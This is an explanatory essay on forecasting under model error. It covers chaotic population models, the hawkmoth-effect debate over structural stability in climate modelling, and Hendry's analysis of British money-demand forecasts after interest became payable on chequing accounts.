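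The researchers got similar results from seven laboratory populations of flour beetles, whose adults eat the eggs and pupae. The beetle data are more realistic but make a less clean test. Ecologists have a good model of these beetles but don't know the exact equations that describe them, so some of the forecast error could be structural.

### Forecasting from similar past states

The winning method searches the record for times that resemble the present and bases its forecast on what happened next. In the top row of the table, the latest value is 0.75. The two closest earlier values, 0.74 and 0.73, were followed by 0.72 and 0.74. The average of those last two, 0.73, is the forecast for year 11. The true equation gives 0.70, so the forecast is off by 0.03, even though the method doesn't use r or assume that it exists.

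A single count is not enough for a forecast when several species interact. There could be 500 rabbits in a year when foxes are scarce or in a year when they are common, and an ecologist who counts only rabbits sees the difference as noise. Munch (2018), in *Noise, nonlinearity, and model-free prediction*, gives such missing information as one reason a system with no randomness can look random. The ecologist can partly make up for it by matching on several years at once. If the rabbit counts went 300, 400, 500, foxes are probably scarce, and if they went 700, 600, 500, foxes are probably common. Takens' theorem supports this method. As *Simplex projection made simple* explains, a plot of one variable against its own earlier values can recover the shape of the whole system's motion. This is how Perretti and colleagues could get the best short-term forecasts from a single series when the system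 had several variables.

Ecologists often use two versions of the method. Simplex projection averages what followed a few close matches, while the S-map uses the whole record and gives closer matches more weight. Both are crude in that they have hardly any fitted numbers, but they are flexible enough to follow almost any pattern in the record.

### Why the fitting failed

To fit the logistic map to 50 years of counts, the procedure has to find a starting population and a value of r that produce a path close to all 50. This is hard because, as the table shows, an error of 0.01 in the starting population puts the path out of step within eight years, even with r exactly right. A small error in r does the same. The procedure can also adjust the path every year to allow for random disturbances, but only by about 0.5%.

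Now compare this with a wrong value of r that gives a steady population at the average of the data. Call the standard deviation of the true population σ. The steady path misses every rise and fall, so its typical error is σ. A chaotic path that has fallen out of step has rises and falls of its own, unrelated to the real ones, and the two sets of variation add up:

σ² + σ² = 2σ², so the typical error is √2 × σ, or about 1.4σ

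Over the whole record, a wrong value of r that produces a steady population can therefore fit better than the right one. The procedure then attributes the jumps in the counts to counting error, which it overestimates. An ecologist who trusted the result would conclude that the population was stable and the surveys were poor, when the population was chaotic and the surveys were more accurate than the fit suggested.

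This calculation comes from Hartig and Dormann (2013), *Does “model-free” forecasting really outperform the “true” model?*, a reply to the original paper. They add that some combinations of parameters and starting values track chaotic data closely, but these lie in such narrow, scattered regions that a search has trouble finding them. Earlier work they cite suggests that, with enough noise, a better search would not help, because the steady values actually have the higher likelihood.

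A longer record would have helped with the parameter error that ruined the portfolios if markets had not changed, but with this kind of parameter error it gives the model's path more time to diverge from the population's actual path.

### Fitting the same model in short pieces

Hartig and Dormann kept the equation but fitted it differently. They split the 50 years into ten five-year pieces and estimated a separate starting population for each, with r and the other parameters the same for all ten. Chaos has little effect over five counts, and the two paths in the table are still close at the fifth value. A path with the right r can therefore follow the real rises and falls better than a flat line, which can't follow them at all.

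They tried both methods on 50 simulated datasets with r = 3.7. The original method gave estimates of r that were too low, usually in the range where the population is stable. The new method was almost free of this bias, and its forecasts were only slightly worse than those from the true parameters. It was also quicker, taking 300,000 recorded search steps instead of five million. When they varied r from 3.2 to 3.9, the original method went wrong as soon as the population became chaotic, which is good evidence that chaos was the cause.

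The repair increased the number of unknowns the model had to fit from four (r, the habitat's capacity, the starting population and the size of the counting error) to thirteen, because the new version has ten starting populations instead of one. The extra unknowns improved the forecasts by letting the model restart whenever its path was about to go wrong, so errors could no longer build up along the record.

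The new method fits a slightly wrong model because it ignores that each piece begins where the last one ended. Hartig and Dormann admit this and defend the method on practical grounds.

Their comparison with the model-free methods is weaker. They compared their own errors with those Perretti and colleagues had published, rather than running the methods themselves. They repaired only the logistic map, the simplest of the four systems, and conjectured that the others would respond in the same way. As in the original paper, each test forecast also started from the true population, which no field ecologist knows. If the true population is 0.30 and a 20% counting error puts the count at 0.36, the correct equation with the correct r forecasts 0.47 for two years ahead instead of the true 0.64. Earlier counts could help to correct the starting figure, but the test doesn't show by how much.

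The result also depends on how far ahead the forecast goes. Over a year or two, the true parameters forecast much better than the wrong ones that predict a steady population. Over long periods they forecast worse, because any chaotic path eventually falls out of step with the real population. Its typical error is then 1.4σ, while that of a flat line is never more than σ.

### "The true model myth"

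In their rejoinder, "The true model myth", Perretti and colleagues objected that real populations differ from the equations ecologists write for them, so success with the true model is of little use to someone who will never have it. They had described the original test as conservative because it gave the mechanistic model an advantage it wouldn't have in the field.

They are right about field ecology, but the claim in their title was about the correct model. For the logistic map, Hartig and Dormann's repair removes most of the evidence for that claim. The right equations can still forecast badly, though, when a standard fitting method gives them the wrong parameter values. Hartig and Dormann accept this, and say that the bias may have gone unnoticed in studies that had only real data.

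*Why preferring parametric forecasting to nonparametric methods?* offers a way to notice it, which is to generate artificial data from the fitted model and check whether they look like the real data. In the logistic case they wouldn't, because very high years lead to low ones in the real counts, and artificial counts from a steady population with large counting errors would have no such pattern. If the model passes the check, the ecologist can also use artificial data to estimate how large its forecast errors are likely to be. The paper argues that model-free methods give forecasts of unknown reliability. That seems too strong, because anyone can hold back the last part of a record and see how well a model-free method predicts it, although a good score on that test applies only while the system goes on as before.

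### Mixing the two

Some researchers combine equations with forecasts based on past states. In *Hybrid Modeling and Prediction of Dynamical Systems*, Hamilton, Lloyd and Flores (2017) replaced some of a mechanistic model's equations with these model-free forecasts. The hybrid has fewer parameters to estimate, and it gave better short-term predictions when the parameters were very uncertain. After earlier work had found a hybrid more accurate, *Forecasting and uncertainty quantification using a hybrid of mechanistic and non-mechanistic models*, by Lagergren, Reeder and colleagues, compared the equations, the model-free method and a hybrid of the two on 21 flour-beetle series.

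With enough data, very large general-purpose models can forecast chaotic systems accurately without being given the equations. In *Model scale versus domain knowledge in statistical forecasting of chaotic systems*, Gilpin (2023) tested 24 forecasting methods on 135 chaotic systems. The best large models stayed accurate for up to about two dozen Lyapunov times, where one Lyapunov time is how long a small error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. When data were scarce, hybrid models that used some physics still had an advantage.

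### What happens with real counts

Ecologists nearly always have little data. In *Complexity is costly*, Ward, Holmes and colleagues (2014) collected 2,379 series of real counts and related measures for birds, mammals and fish, each with at least 25 years of data. They set aside the last five years of each series, fitted 49 forecasting models to the rest, and then predicted the missing years. The models ranged from straight lines to neural networks and included simplex projection and the S-map, but none was a detailed biological model.

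The most accurate forecast overall was that the population would stay at its last recorded value. For birds, mammals and marine fish, the best of the other models only matched this rule or beat it slightly, while simplex projection and the S-map did clearly worse. This surprised Ward and colleagues, because in every group a rise one year tended to precede a fall the next, which a model could exploit. But with so few noisy observations, estimating even one or two parameters added about as much error to the forecasts as it removed.

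Salmon were the exception. Pink and sockeye salmon have regular cycles, and simplex projection did as well as the best simple models and better than using the last recorded value as the forecast. The best-known success of the model-free approach also involved salmon. Quanta Magazine (2015) reported that Sugihara's team had used the approach, with sea surface temperatures, to predict the 2014 salmon run in Canada's Fraser River more precisely than any other method. But one good year is weak evidence, and salmon are the animals for which Ward and colleagues would have expected the approach to work.

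The crude rule's success here is a better guide to everyday practice than the simulated contest. A model-free method finds plenty of close matches in fifty counts from a chaotic system with one variable, but it may find none in twenty-five counts of a bird whose numbers depend on weather, food and predators.

### When conditions change

Hartig and Dormann list transferability, a model's ability to work under conditions other than those it was built for, among the advantages of mechanistic models. They didn't test this, and nothing changed partway through their simulations. The logistic map illustrates the argument. Suppose hunters begin to take a quarter of the animals each year, just after breeding. An ecologist with the right equation multiplies r by 0.75, lowering it from 3.7 to about 2.8, and correctly predicts that the chaos will end and the population will settle at 0.64. If the population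 is at 0.75 one year, the equation gives 0.53 for the next. A forecaster using past states still predicts 0.73, because every matching state comes from before the hunting, and will keep making such errors until the record contains enough hunted years.

The advantage depends on knowing that the hunting has begun and having a good estimate of r. If the original fitting method had put r at 2.8, the ecologist would think the population had been stable all along. *An algebraic formula, deep learning and a novel SEIR-type model* describes the same trade-off in epidemics. A curve fitted to cases during a lockdown stops predicting them accurately when the lockdown ends. Mechanistic equations can allow for the change, but their many parameters are hard to estimate from the data.

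The direct evidence on transfer is mixed. In *Inference of transmission dynamics and retrospective forecast of invasive meningococcal disease*, three mechanistic models consistently beat a standard statistical one over a period that included a 2011 change in adolescent vaccination. But the statistical model's forecast ranges were too wide, so its poor score may have had little to do with the vaccine. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* compared 14 mechanistic and statistical models on widely varied simulated epidemics, and each model was the best on some forecasts and the worst on others.

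Cell biologists now face the same question about models that predict how cells respond to new drugs. *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells* (2026) notes that researchers widely assume known biochemical rules help a model transfer to new cell types and treatments, and proposes a test. Two models would have the same size, training data, tuning and amount of computation, but only one would contain the rules. Any difference in how well they predicted unseen cases would be due to the rules. Ecologists could run the same comparison on a population before and after a change in hunting.

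## Forecasting with a nearly correct equation

Even if the ecologists in the last case knew the right equation, they had to estimate its parameters. In a thought experiment from the philosophy of science, a forecaster has unlimited computing power and nothing to estimate, but the equation is very slightly wrong. The system doesn't shift either, so if the forecasts fail, the cause is structural error.

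### The demon's apprentices

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the state of everything in it, and so could calculate the entire future. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) gives this demon two apprentices, who can calculate as fast as their master but know less. The Senior Apprentice has the true equation but can't measure the starting point exactly. The Freshman can't measure it exactly either, and also has the wrong equation.

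The demon sets them to forecast the fish in a pond, week by week. Let x be the number of fish as a fraction of the most the pond can hold, and x' the same fraction a week later. The Freshman uses the logistic map from the last section, with a growth factor of 4, which makes it chaotic:

x' = 4x(1 − x)

The fish really follow

x' = 0.9 × 4x(1 − x) + 0.1 × (16/5) × x(1 − 2x² + x³)

The comparison is easier with u standing for x(1 − x), because the two equations then become

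Freshman: x' = 4u

Truth: x' = 3.92u + 0.32u²

The difference between the two is 0.08u(1 − 4u), which is largest when u is 1/8, where the pond is about 15% or 85% full. At those levels, the Freshman predicts 0.500 for the following week, and the true value is 0.495. The equation's largest one-week error is therefore 0.005, or half a percent of the pond's capacity, and the two curves nearly coincide on a graph.

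Tuning the 4 would not make the Freshman's equation correct. The best value, about 3.986, only cuts the largest gap from 0.005 to 0.0034, because the missing u² term bends the curve in a way that no multiple of u can match.

### Eight weeks with two equations

Suppose the pond starts exactly one-fifth full and both apprentices know it. The Freshman works out week 1, puts the answer back into the equation to get week 2, and so on. The last row of the table shows how far off the Freshman would be if each week's forecast started from the true count instead of the previous forecast.

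| Week | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freshman's equation | 0.200 | 0.640 | 0.922 | 0.289 | 0.822 | 0.585 | 0.971 | 0.113 | 0.402 |
| True equation | 0.200 | 0.635 | 0.925 | 0.272 | 0.790 | 0.660 | 0.896 | 0.370 | 0.931 |
| Gap | 0 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.017 | 0.032 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.256 | 0.529 |
| Gap if restarted weekly | 0 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

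By week 8, the Freshman expects the pond to be less than half full, but the pond is nearly at capacity. Always guessing "half full" would have been more accurate in both of the last two weeks.

The equation is no worse in week 8 than in week 1. What has changed is the number the Freshman puts into it. If the Freshman's figure for one week is a and the true figure is b, then the gap a week later is

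new gap = 4(1 − a − b) × old gap + that week's fresh error

In week 6, a is 0.971 and b is 0.896, so the multiplier is about −3.47. It turns a gap of 0.075 into one of −0.261, and the new error of 0.005 brings that to −0.256, where the minus sign means that the Freshman's forecast is now too low. The multiplier varies with the state of the pond. Between weeks 5 and 6 it was close to −1, so the size of the gap hardly changed. On average, though, a small gap doubles every week under the Freshman's equation, and 0.005 doubled seven times is 0.64.

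Nearly all the error at week 8 therefore comes from errors made in the first few weeks. The weekly restart works so well because it corrects these errors before they can grow. It makes the forecast adaptive without improving the equation, but only someone who needs to know about next week can use it. A fish farmer who has to order feed eight weeks ahead can't wait for the counts. Hartig and Dormann's repair of the logistic map, which fitted the record in five-year pieces, also relied on errors having little time to grow over short stretches.

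### Uncertain starts and wrong equations

An error in the starting count would have grown in the same way, as it did for the two populations in the last section. This is the butterfly effect. To cope with it, forecasters normally run the equation from many starting points, all consistent with the measurements, and calculate probabilities from where the runs end up. In a companion paper, Bradley, Frigg and colleagues note that forecasters use this method with models of weather, climate, financial markets and river flows.

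The method works for the Senior Apprentice. Suppose the count shows only that the pond is between 0.1999 and 0.2001 full. Under the true equation, it will then be between about 0.91 and 0.95 full at week 8. The Senior can't predict the exact value but gives a range that contains it. A less precise count would have widened the range, making the forecast less informative but not misleading.

The Freshman runs the same starting points through the wrong equation and gets a range of 0.37 to 0.43, which doesn't overlap the true range. Adding more starting points wouldn't help, because they would all go through the same wrong equation. A more precise count would make the forecast worse by narrowing the range around a wrong value.

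Frigg and colleagues simulated this test with 1,024 starting points, dividing the scale from empty to full into 32 equal bins. The apprentices' probabilities agreed fairly well after two and four weeks but had almost nothing in common after eight. The researchers then repeated the test from 2,048 randomly chosen starts. At eight weeks, the Freshman's probabilities were close to the Senior's in only about a quarter of cases, and in almost half they were about as badly wrong as in the first run. The Freshman can't tell which cases are which without the true equation.

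Erica Thompson, a climate researcher, coined the term "hawkmoth effect", after a moth that is better camouflaged than a butterfly. Frigg and colleagues use it for cases where a small error in a model's structure makes its predictions useless. They consider it worse than the butterfly effect because forecasters can address that by running a model from many starting points, but have no equally effective remedy for structural error.

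A forecaster could try to fix this by assigning probabilities to equations as well and averaging over many of them. Frigg and colleagues object that nobody can define the set of all possible equations for a pond, that there is no natural mathematical way to spread probability over such a set, and that the forecaster may not think of the true equation.

These objections rule out a perfect remedy, but a rough one does quite well here. Suppose the Freshman doesn't know what is missing from the equation but suspects that its weekly forecasts could be off by 0.005. If the Freshman widens only the first week's forecast, from 0.640 to a range of 0.635 to 0.645, the range at week 8 runs from almost 0 to 0.95. That is nearly useless as a forecast, but it includes the true value and wouldn't tempt anyone into a large bet. The Freshman could get the figure of 0.005 by comparing past one-week forecasts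 with what happened. In practice, many systems don't have a long record of such comparisons, and errors in ordinary conditions may be smaller than future ones.

### Betting on the forecasts

At four weeks the Freshman's probabilities looked close to the Senior's. To test whether they are good enough, the Freshman opens a casino where people bet on which of the 32 bins the pond will be in four weeks later. The odds are the reciprocals of the Freshman's probabilities, so a winning £1 bet on a bin with a probability of 0.1 returns £10.

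Nine gamblers who knew nothing about fish started with £1,000 each. In every round, the first bet a tenth of their money on any outcome to which the Freshman gave a probability above 1/2. The second did the same for probabilities between 1/4 and 1/2, and so on down to the ninth, who bet on outcomes with probabilities below 1/256. After 2,500 rounds, seven gamblers had at least ten times their original money and two were broke. Frigg and colleagues then gave the casino £1 million and played the game from 2,048 different starting points. The casino failed within a few rounds in most games and never lasted beyond 40.

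People with no information beat the house because the model's mistakes lose the house more than they gain it. Suppose the model gives one bin a probability of 0.3 and another 0.1, and the true probabilities are the other way round. A gambler who puts £1 on each expects to get back 0.1 × £3.33 from the first and 0.3 × £10 from the second, or £3.33 in all for £2 staked. The house can gain no more than the stake when the model overrates an outcome, but it can lose many times the stake when the model underrates one.

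The Freshman's casino also has no margin, so even with perfect probabilities it would only break even on average. No real bookmaker or insurer sets prices like that. The experiment shows that someone who prices bets at exactly the estimated probabilities can lose a lot of money from modest errors in them, but not that the probabilities are worthless.

Frigg and colleagues suggest a remedy much like a margin. The Freshman gives every outcome at least some minimum probability, whatever the model gives, which caps the payout. With a minimum of 0.05, which limits the return on a £1 bet to £20, two gamblers still made money. With 0.1 only one did, and with 0.2 none did. These "probabilities" add up to more than one, so the usual theory of rational choice no longer applies to them, and Frigg and colleagues leave open how a government or company should use them. The minimum also protects the Freshman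 at the customers' expense, because they get poor odds on events that the model had correctly rated as rare.

The casino stands for anyone who has to set prices from a model's output, such as an insurer covering flood damage. In *Escape from model land*, Thompson, who named the effect, and Leonard Smith, one of the thought experiment's inventors, later gave similar advice to users of simulations in general. They argue that decisions hold up better when based on a best estimate of real-world quantities than on what is optimal inside an imperfect model.

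### Structural stability

Frigg and colleagues acknowledge that one example about fish can't show that other models behave in the same way. Their argument for a general problem rests on structural stability, a concept from the mathematics of changing systems. A system is structurally stable if every sufficiently small change to its equation leaves the overall pattern of its behaviour the same. The pattern counts as the same if we can stretch and bend the scale on which we measure the system, without tearing it, so that every path under the old equation becomes a path under the new one. For example, a system that settles to a steady level must still settle, though perhaps at a slightly different level.

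In 1962, Mauricio Peixoto showed that structural stability is "generic" for smooth systems with two variables changing continuously in time, meaning that every such system is either structurally stable or arbitrarily close to one that is. These systems can't be chaotic, however, and in 1966 Stephen Smale showed that the result fails in higher dimensions, where some systems have no structurally stable system near them. Frigg and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a nonlinear model for prediction should have to show that the model is stable. The last step of their argument is that a lack of structural stability leads to misleading probabilities, which they consider plausible but for which they know of no rigorous proof.

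Smale's proof that stable systems are "not generic" shows only that some regions of the space of possible systems contain no stable ones. Most systems may still be stable, just as most people in a country may live near a pharmacy even if some districts have none. Lam (2021) makes this point in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, a review of the dispute by a philosopher on neither side, and notes that the theorem leaves open whether whole classes of climate models are stable.

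### The critics' case

The philosopher Eric Winsberg has led the opposition, first with William Goodwin and then with two other colleagues. In *An antidote for hawkmoths*, Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017) identify two arguments for a general hawkmoth effect, the fish example and the appeal to structural stability. They prove two theorems that bear on these arguments and conclude that both fail.

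They argue, in part, that the comparison with the butterfly effect doesn't hold. In a strongly chaotic system, almost every nearby starting point leads to a different future, and the gap grows exponentially at a rate mathematicians can calculate. A lack of structural stability means that some small change to the equation would alter the pattern of behaviour, but it doesn't determine how large the difference would be or how soon it would appear. Even "almost every nearby equation" is hard to define, because two equations, unlike two fish counts, have no single natural measure of the distance between them.

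A pendulum without friction would swing forever, but even the slightest friction eventually stops it, so the frictionless equation is not structurally stable. But if friction shortens each swing by 0.1%, a forecast that ignores it will overestimate the tenth swing by only about 1%. By the thousandth swing, the real pendulum's swing has shrunk to 37% of its original size, and the forecast is useless.

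The fish example shows that two equations can share a pattern of behaviour and still give incompatible forecasts. Both equations give 0 after an empty or a full pond, both peak at exactly 1 after a half-full one, and a suitable stretching of the scale turns every path of one into a path of the other. Mathematicians would therefore class their behaviour as the same, yet the forecasts separated within eight weeks. A model that lacks structural stability can also forecast well for a long time. The Freshman's forecasts failed because ordinary chaos amplified a small error, and theorems about structural stability are a poor guide to where else that will happen.

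### Which small changes count

The critics also question the use of arbitrary small changes to an equation, because if any small change is allowed, almost any equation can be made to look fragile. For example, if the number of fish in a pond never changes, the equation is x' = x, which is not at all chaotic. Adding 0.005 every week is a change no larger than the Freshman's error, but after 100 weeks the forecast is off by half the pond. Requiring a polynomial, like the demon's fourth-power equation, hardly narrows the choice, because polynomials can approximate any continuous curve on a limited range as closely as we like.

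That some small change can ruin a model's forecast is therefore weak evidence against the model. A better comparison would use changes the modeller has some reason to expect, such as a disease that spreads faster when the pond is crowded. The thought experiment gives no biological reason for the demon's extra term.

This is a good objection to the general argument, but it matters less for the demon's pond, because chaos there would amplify the effect of almost any missing term of that size. In the pond where nothing changes, however, the small errors add up to the earlier total only if they all go in the same direction. If the weekly error of 0.005 were equally likely to be too high or too low, the typical total after 100 weeks would be only 0.05, a tenth as much.

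In the abstract of *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, which they revised up to 2020, the critics accept that errors in a model's structure seem in some cases to destroy a forecast faster than the system's ordinary chaos would. They say the open question is how common those cases are.

### Weather, climate and long-run averages

The dispute became heated because of climate models. Frigg and colleagues had in mind a British project, UKCP09, which offered detailed probabilities for, say, the temperature on London's hottest day in 2080. They added that their argument cast no doubt on human-caused climate change, which basic physics and observations support. Nabergall and colleagues reply that the argument can't be limited in this way, because it doesn't distinguish detailed forecasts from coarse ones, or forecasts for ten years ahead from those for a hundred. And according to the Intergovernmental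 Panel on Climate Change, scientists can't attribute warming to human activity without a model, because nobody can observe a world without that activity.

Winsberg and Goodwin had earlier argued that climate projections are the wrong target for this criticism. A weather forecast starts from today's conditions and predicts a particular day, whereas a climate projection estimates how long-run averages would change if, say, carbon dioxide doubled. The projection is meant not to depend on the starting conditions, so a forecaster can lose track of the exact path, as the Freshman did, and still estimate the average well.

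The pond gives this argument some support. By weeks 16 and 32, the two apprentices' probabilities had begun to look alike again because both were approaching the pond's long-run pattern. The Freshman's forecasts were good at first, seriously misleading in the middle, and then vague but roughly right. Frigg and colleagues reply that similar equations may not have similar long-run patterns, and that the climate is itself changing, so it has no fixed pattern to approach. Both points are sound, but they show only that a model's averages might be wrong. Other evidence is needed to tell whether a given climate model's averages are wrong, and by how much.

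### The 2022 reply

In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, Frigg and Smith (2022) count at least four publications in which Winsberg and various co-authors dismissed their argument, and maintain that all the criticisms fail. They restate their claim conditionally, saying that if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, structural error limits in principle how well the model can supply probabilities for decisions. The 2014 abstract made the stronger claim that the slightest structural error compromises a nonlinear model's predictions. The conditional version is easier to defend, but anyone using a particular model still has to find out whether it is structurally unstable and how soon the limits take effect.

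Lam finds the two sides closer than their language suggests. Both accept that structural error is a worry in some cases, and they disagree mainly about how many. Lam defends research into stability against the critics, because a change in a system's pattern of behaviour can matter for a decision even when nobody can assign it a rate. But Lam would not require climate models to be structurally stable before they are used, since that might disqualify most of them. It is more useful to require that the particular prediction someone relies on be stable enough for its purpose.

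### What extra detail buys

How quickly errors grow also determines how much a forecaster gains by making a model more detailed. Suppose a forecast stops being useful once its error reaches 0.35, which is about the typical error of always guessing "half full" under the Freshman's equation. The Freshman's error starts at 0.005 and doubles every week, so it reaches 0.35 in a little over six weeks. If years of research into fish made the equation ten times more accurate, the forecast would stay useful for only about three weeks longer, because error grows tenfold in just over three doublings. In the pond where nothing changes, the error grows by 0.005 a week, so the forecast stays useful for 70 weeks, and the same research would extend that to 700.

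A forecaster can estimate which of these situations is closer to their own without knowing the true equation. They can sort past forecasts by how far ahead they were made, then see how fast the errors grew and when they became larger than those of a crude rule. When there are too few past forecasts, as with projections for 2080, they can replace an uncertain component of the model with plausible alternatives and see whether the result they need changes. If the alternatives give similar average temperatures but different temperatures for London's hottest day, the forecaster has more reason to trust the average, though all the alternatives may share the same mistake.

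## Forecasting British money demand after a change in the law

The demon's pond and the simulated animal populations each followed one rule from start to finish. In an economy, laws, taxes and banking habits change, sometimes within months. In *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-correction Systems*, the Oxford economist David Hendry (2005) argues that most of the damage to economic forecasts comes from location shifts, like the drop in bread sales that made the bakery's fitted rule lose its lead.

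Hendry's example is M1, the money that people and firms in Britain kept in cash and in bank accounts they could draw on at once. In the mid-1980s M1 grew much faster than a well-fitted model predicted, and the model's forecasts stayed far too low for five years.

### A model with a level to return to

Anyone who keeps money in an account that pays no interest gives up what it could earn elsewhere. When interest rates rise, people therefore want to hold less money relative to their spending. If they have more than they want, they run it down, and if they have less, they build it up, but only gradually. An equilibrium-correction model puts this into an equation. The simplest version is

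growth over the next quarter = γ + α × (x − μ) + noise

Here x is money held relative to spending, after allowing for interest rates and inflation. It is in logarithms, so a change of 0.01 is about 1%. The equilibrium mean, μ, is the level around which x has moved in the past, γ is the normal growth rate, and α sets how strongly x returns to μ. For British money α was about −0.1, so people closed about a tenth of any gap each quarter. If x was 0.10 above μ, forecast growth was one percentage point below normal.

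While μ stays constant, this correction improves forecasts, because money well above its usual level will probably fall. Most models economists use have the same feature under other names. Hendry puts almost all regressions in this class, along with the large models that central banks build from economic theory, because each has a fixed average to which its forecasts return.

### Interest on chequing accounts

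The M1 data begin in 1963. For the first twenty years of data, the model measured the cost of holding money by the interest rate on three-month loans to local authorities. This was reasonable as long as ordinary chequing accounts paid no interest. According to Hendry, a Banking Act of 1984 then legalised interest on those accounts. The new interest-bearing accounts paid an average of about 7.2% over the following years, which reduced the cost of holding money by the same amount.

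In the model, a rise of one percentage point in that cost reduces the amount of money people want to hold by about 7.3%. A fall of 7.2 points should therefore raise μ by 7.3 × 0.072, or about 0.53, which Hendry describes as roughly half the money stock. The model had no term for interest paid on chequing accounts, so its owners left μ unchanged.

The change was less sudden than the date of one law suggests. A written answer of 15 June 1977 in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, shows that M1 already included some interest-bearing deposits, mostly large "wholesale" ones. At the end of 1979, interest-bearing deposits made up £4.3 billion of the £29.9 billion in M1, or 14%, according to a table in Hansard for 25 July 1985. When M1 began growing faster in 1984, the Bank of England's regular review, *Operation of monetary policy*, attributed this largely to interest-bearing deposits, and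 partly to new types of account at the big high-street banks. By November 1985, a later issue put interest-bearing deposits at £24.5 billion of the £58.8 billion in M1, or 42%. They accounted for £5.1 billion of the £5.6 billion by which M1 had grown in six months.

### Why the old model kept missing

Suppose normal growth is zero, there is no noise, and x starts at its old equilibrium of 0. The equilibrium then jumps to 0.5. People close a tenth of the remaining gap each quarter by adding to their money, so their money grows by 5% in the first quarter, 4.5% in the second, and so on. The table compares this growth with three forecasts, each made one quarter ahead.

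| Quarter after the shift | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual growth (%) | 5.00 | 4.50 | 4.05 | 2.39 | 0.68 |
| Old model | 0.00 | −0.50 | −0.95 | −2.61 | −4.32 |
| Same growth as last quarter | 0.00 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 2.66 | 0.75 |
| Old model, differenced | 0.00 | 4.50 | 4.05 | 2.39 | 0.68 |

The old model's forecast is 5 percentage points too low every time. In the first quarter it misses the rise in money. The model treats the extra money as a surplus that people are about to spend, so its forecast drops as they hold more. By the twentieth quarter, money has almost settled at its new level, but the model forecasts a fall of more than 4%.

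The constant error follows from the equation. Actual growth is α × (x − new μ), and the forecast is α × (x − old μ). When we subtract one from the other, x cancels:

actual − forecast = −α × (new μ − old μ) = 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05

No term in this expression shrinks over time, and a more accurate value of x would make no difference. From the second quarter onwards, the model's correction and the true one have opposite signs. The overlap in the half-overlap condition is therefore negative, and a forecast of no growth would have been better.

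The naive rule, "the same growth as last quarter", misses the shift when it happens but is only half a point out one quarter later, because last quarter's growth then includes the response to the new equilibrium. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, point out that the latest growth figure reflects everything acting on the economy, including causes the forecaster doesn't know about. They add that such a rule doesn't really forecast events but follows closely behind them.

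### Differencing and intercept correction

The last row of the table comes from differencing the old model. The forecaster takes the equation for next quarter and subtracts the equation for the current one. Since γ and μ are the same in both, they drop out, leaving

forecast growth = last quarter's growth + α × last quarter's growth

With α at −0.1, the forecast is nine-tenths of last quarter's growth. It is exactly right from the second quarter on, because growth shrinks by a tenth each quarter as people approach the new level. The forecaster keeps the estimate of α from the old data and drops only the fixed level.

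An intercept correction gives the same forecast by adding last quarter's error to the old model's new forecast. In the second quarter, the old model forecasts −0.5% and its last error was 5 points, so the corrected forecast is 4.5%. The two methods are algebraically identical for forecasts one quarter ahead. Forecasters have long used their judgement to make similar adjustments when a model's forecasts drift away from the data.

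Refitting the old model as new data arrive also helps eventually, because money no longer returns to the old level and the estimate of α therefore shrinks towards zero. The model gradually loses its equilibrium and becomes a model of growth rates.

Sometimes a shift changes the trend itself rather than causing a single step, and a fixed correction soon becomes too small. Castle, Doornik and Hendry, in *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend*, look for a run of growing errors with the same sign. They first offset each error separately, then replace these corrections with a new trend.

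### Six times the squared error

Real data also contain noise. Hendry sets it at 0.015, meaning that money typically grows about 1.5 percentage points more or less in a quarter than the equation implies. After the shift, the old model's expected squared error is its squared bias plus the variance of the noise:

0.05² + 0.015² = 0.002725

The naive rule has very little bias, but it treats last quarter's noise as if it would happen again. Its error therefore contains two quarters of noise:

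2 × 0.015² = 0.00045

The old model's squared error is about six times as large. (Hendry's full formula for the naive rule also allows for the pull of equilibrium, which adds only half a per cent to its figure.)

The old model does even worse with the level of money, because errors in growth add up. Its year-ahead forecast is 0.17 too low, and over a long enough period the gap approaches 0.5, or 33 times the typical quarterly noise.

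By the same calculation, the naive rule forecasts better than the old model once the equilibrium has moved by more than about 0.15, because the model's squared bias then exceeds the 0.000225 that extra noise adds to the naive rule's squared error. If the equilibrium hasn't moved, the naive rule has twice the model's squared error. For shifts as large as 0.5, the naive rule has the lower average squared error over the long run if more than about one in eleven quarters falls after a shift that nobody has corrected for. So a forecaster can believe that the equation is right most of the time and still have good reason to prefer the naive rule.

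Even if nothing shifts, the naive rule can forecast better than the model when the model leaves out an influence that changes slowly. Last quarter's growth contains most of that influence, which the model's forecast misses entirely. In one of Hendry's examples, the naive rule has the smaller error if at least three-quarters of the missing influence carries over from one quarter to the next.

### Twenty quarters of forecasts

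Hendry tested these methods by forecasting the growth of M1 after inflation, one quarter ahead, for each of the 20 quarters from the third quarter of 1984 to the second quarter of 1989. The root mean squared error is the square root of the average squared error. A positive mean error means the forecasts were too low on average.

| Method | Mean error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4.4% | 4.9% |
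| Same growth as last quarter | less than 0.001% | 2.25% |
| Average growth over recent quarters | −0.07% | 1.8% |
| Old model, differenced | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| Model with the corrected interest rate | 0.06% | 1.14% |
| Corrected model, differenced | 0.05% | 1.79% |

The old model forecast a large fall in money during the largest sustained rise on record. Its squared error was 4.7 times that of the naive rule, not far from the calculated ratio of six. About four-fifths of that error came from its forecasts being too low on average, as the theory predicts.

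The corrected model subtracts the interest that chequing accounts paid from the interest available elsewhere. Until 1984 these accounts paid no interest, so the two models have the same fitted numbers and fit the data equally well. Afterwards, the corrected model's error was smaller than the 1.3% typical on the data used for fitting. The old model had therefore correctly described how people respond to the cost of holding money, but it failed because one of its inputs no longer measured that cost.

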